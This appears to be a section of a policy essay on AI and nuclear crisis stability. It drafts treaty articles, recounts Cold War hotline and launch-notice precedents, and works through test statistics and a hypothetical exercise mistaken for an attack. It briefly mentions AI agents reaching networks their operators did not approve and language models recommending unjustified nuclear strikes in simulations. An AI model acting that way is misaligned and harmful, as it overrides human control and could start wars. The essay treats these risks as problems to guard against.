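An attack on a warning network is especially dangerous because the victim may take it for the start of a nuclear strike. Generative models make such attacks easier to run at scale. An AI agent that finds its own way through a network may also reach computers its operator did not intend it to access.

> Article 12. No party shall use cyber operations to disrupt or alter another party's nuclear command, early-warning or crisis communication systems, or to corrupt the data those systems depend on. Each party shall use controls outside the model to confine any AI agent used in cyber operations to networks that a person has approved.

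The Future of Life Institute proposes a similar prohibition that also covers poisoned training data. The first sentence of Article 12 doesn't mention AI because the victim can't tell whether a person or an AI agent wrote the commands. If the ban covered only AI agents, any accused government could say that a person wrote them.

Espionage is the difficult case. Article 12 allows intelligence agencies to read their rivals' command networks if they change nothing, but a defender who finds an intruder can't tell whether the intruder came to read or to sabotage. A ban on entry would be safer, but it would be much harder to get states to sign. Armed forces would also object that some satellites warn of both nuclear and conventional missiles. Blinding those satellites would be useful in a conventional war, so a state that complied with Article 12 would give up a real advantage.

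### Hotlines, naval signals and launch notices

Fujimoto and Benz suggest it may be too early for AI arms control in the strict sense, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. They recommend confidence-building measures in the meantime, which lower suspicion through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons. Several Cold War agreements worked this way.

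During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long letter from Nikita Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach Washington. The following June, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link. They used a teleprinter instead of a telephone so that leaders would have a written text and time to consider it, and could not misjudge a tone of voice. Each side wrote in its own language and encrypted its messages with key tapes that the two embassies had delivered in advance. Without the tape, an outsider could not read or forge a message. In the 1967 Middle East war, Washington used the line to explain that American aircraft had suddenly taken off in the Mediterranean to help a US ship that Israel had attacked.

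A hotline is useless if the other side doesn't answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with harassment between US and Soviet warships and aircraft, without limiting the size of either navy. The two navies promised to keep their distance, to stop practising attacks by aiming guns and missile launchers at each other's ships, and to announce manoeuvres with agreed signals. Their officers met every year to review incidents in private. A captain who saw a gun turn towards him after 1972 had more reason to take it seriously, because the other side had promised not to do that for show. Similarly, a rule against using AI agents to probe warning networks would make a real probe easier to recognise.

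Under a 1988 agreement, Moscow and Washington tell each other at least 24 hours ahead when and where they will launch a long-range missile and where it will land. The notice lets radar crews expect the launch, but only if it reaches them. In January 1995 Norway notified Moscow before launching a research rocket, but the notice didn't reach the Russian radar operators. The alarm went up to Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was activated before officers saw that the rocket was heading out to sea.

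The closest precedent for AI malfunctions is less famous. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create a risk of nuclear war. A modern version might read:

> Article 13. A party shall warn the others at once if a covered system malfunctions in a way that could look like an attack, and at least a day before an exercise that moves or fires long-range missiles. Each party shall staff a channel for these messages day and night and answer questions within ten minutes. A prompt warning shall not count as evidence of a breach. Article 14. Every message on the channel, and every public order to cease fire or surrender, shall carry a digital signature that the other parties can check.

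The last sentence of Article 13 is there because a government will hesitate to admit that its drone crossed a border by mistake if the admission could start an investigation. The government would still owe compensation for any damage.

A digital signature serves the same purpose as the old key tapes. The sender's computer combines the message with a secret key to produce a short code, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If a forger changes one word, the check fails. Governments could exchange the public keys in person in peacetime. Soldiers could then ignore an unsigned video of their president ordering them to surrender, if they have a working device and the time to use it.

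The method can't expose every fake. A missing signature wouldn't show that a recording of a secret order to attack was forged, because governments don't sign secret orders for their enemies to verify.

### What 3,000 calm answers would prove

Article 3 requires states to test these systems before use. For crisis advice, testers would mainly want to know how often a model recommends an unjustified attack. They can use the same calculation that gave 300 clean cases for a 1% error rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no such advice in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* for large *n*, so testers need about 3,000 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one run fails, they need roughly 4,700 runs in total.

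Small tests prove very little by this measure. Elbaum and Panter saw no nuclear attacks in ten games after they told the model to write down ways to de-escalate. That result is compatible with nuclear attacks occurring at a true rate of up to 26% of games.

Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 isn't reassuring in a long crisis. If a headquarters asked for advice 20 times a day for a month, it would have about a 45% chance of receiving at least one such recommendation, although its officers might reject it.

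The 3,000 runs also cover only one situation. Testing twenty scenarios in two languages, each with and without a deadline, would mean 80 combinations at 3,000 runs each, or 240,000 runs. That is fewer than the number of answers Jensen and colleagues collected for their benchmark. At 5,000 word fragments a run, the eight-chip server from the inspection example could finish in about six days, even at its slower speed. Computing time is therefore a small obstacle. Choosing the scenarios is much harder, because the next crisis will probably differ from all twenty.

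Fujimoto and Benz argue that no verification method for AI can detect a harmful outcome before it happens. Researchers who study the inner workings of language models can't yet offer evidence that all experts would accept. The Future of Life Institute adds that nobody has data from a real nuclear exchange between two states, so any simulation of one rests on assumptions.

Nobody can certify how a model will behave in a real crisis, but tests can still disqualify one. If a model recommends a launch in 50 of 3,000 runs, that is reason enough to keep it out of a command post, even if no one understands how it works internally. A treaty should use tests to reject systems, but it shouldn't relax Articles 10 and 11 for a system that passes.

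### An exercise that looks like an attack

A hypothetical case shows how the clauses work together. Two nuclear-armed states, A and B, have joined the treaty and are not at war. B is rehearsing a missile launch near the border. It notified A the day before, but an official in A's foreign ministry filed the notice and forgot to pass it on. A's warning centre uses a language model to summarise drone pictures and intercepted radio messages.

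| Minute | Event | What the treaty does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | B's crews drive their launchers out of the sheds and radio a practice launch order. | Article 13 required the notice, but A's warning centre never received it. |
| 2 | A's model reports that B will fire within the hour and recommends destroying the launchers first. | Article 3 makes A record the advice. Nothing stops the model from giving it. |
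| 4 | A general asks for permission to strike. | Article 11 starts the fifteen-minute wait. |
| 6 | Two officers listen to the intercepts and check the radars, which show no missiles in flight. | Article 11 makes them look at the evidence themselves. |
| 8 | A asks B what is happening. | Article 13 gives B ten minutes to answer. |
| 11 | A fake video of B's president ordering an attack spreads online. | Article 14 is no help, since a real secret order would be unsigned too. |
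| 15 | B replies that this is an exercise and gives the number of its notice. | Article 14 shows that the reply really came from B. |
| 17 | A finds the notice and asks B to lower its missiles. A's drones watch the crews do it. | The channel lets B prove its answer with an action. |
| 19 | The wait ends and the general withdraws the request. | Article 11 has delayed the strike long enough for A to learn the truth. |

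B's reply at minute 15 would not have been enough on its own, because a government about to attack would also claim to be holding an exercise. Lowering the missiles was more convincing, since it would have delayed a real attack.

A small change makes every clause fail. Suppose a storm forced B to move the exercise 300 kilometres south, and nobody updated the notice. The officers listen to the intercept and hear a launch order that sounds real, because armies rehearse with realistic orders. The radars show nothing, which is also what they would show just before an attack. B's duty officer, who has only the old notice, replies that the exercise is in the north, and A's staff conclude he is lying. By minute 19 two people have examined the evidence, the channel has worked and every signature is valid, but A's president still orders the strike.

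The UN Charter would almost certainly forbid that attack, but the president believes it is self-defence. Radars could help Petrov check whether missiles were in the air, but no sensor can show what B intends to do next. The treaty could require updated notices and better-informed duty officers, which would prevent this particular war but might not catch another mix-up.

### Does delay favour the attacker?

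Sometimes the exercise is a cover for an attack. The Warsaw Pact held manoeuvres around Czechoslovakia before invading it in August 1968, and Russian troops who had come to Belarus for exercises attacked Ukraine from there in February 2022. If B were preparing a real attack, its victim's compliance with Article 11 would give B's crews fifteen more minutes to fire, even though B would be breaking the treaty by attacking.

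Article 11 reduces this drawback by delaying only attacks. At minute 4, A could put its air defences on alert, move its leaders to shelters and disperse its own missiles. Dispersal might alarm B, so A would be wise to explain it on the channel. If B fired, the wait would end as soon as two kinds of sensor confirmed the missiles.

The remaining disadvantage to A depends on how much of its force would survive a first strike. According to the Future of Life Institute, the United States, Russia, Britain and France rely more heavily on submarines, which are hard to find. China depends on mobile land-based launchers, which are safe only while the other side doesn't know where they are. Su and colleagues warn that AI could help an enemy track such launchers and so tempt their owner to use them early. China therefore has the most to fear from waiting. It would also gain from the rule, because an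 American commander whose software had found the launchers would have to wait before attacking them. But Beijing might doubt that a promise to wait fifteen minutes would offer much protection against an enemy that had already decided to strike.

The main argument for waiting is that attacks are far rarer than exercises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A's software watches 1,000 exercises, one of which hides a real attack. If it catches the real attack and wrongly flags only 1% of the others, it raises about ten false alarms for one true one. A general who strikes at every alarm would then start about ten wars by mistake to pre-empt one real attack. Waiting fifteen minutes won't expose all ten mistakes, but a state that could survive the real attack would still do better to wait. A state that expected to lose its whole arsenal in that time would probably refuse to sign Article 11 until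 it had a force that could survive.
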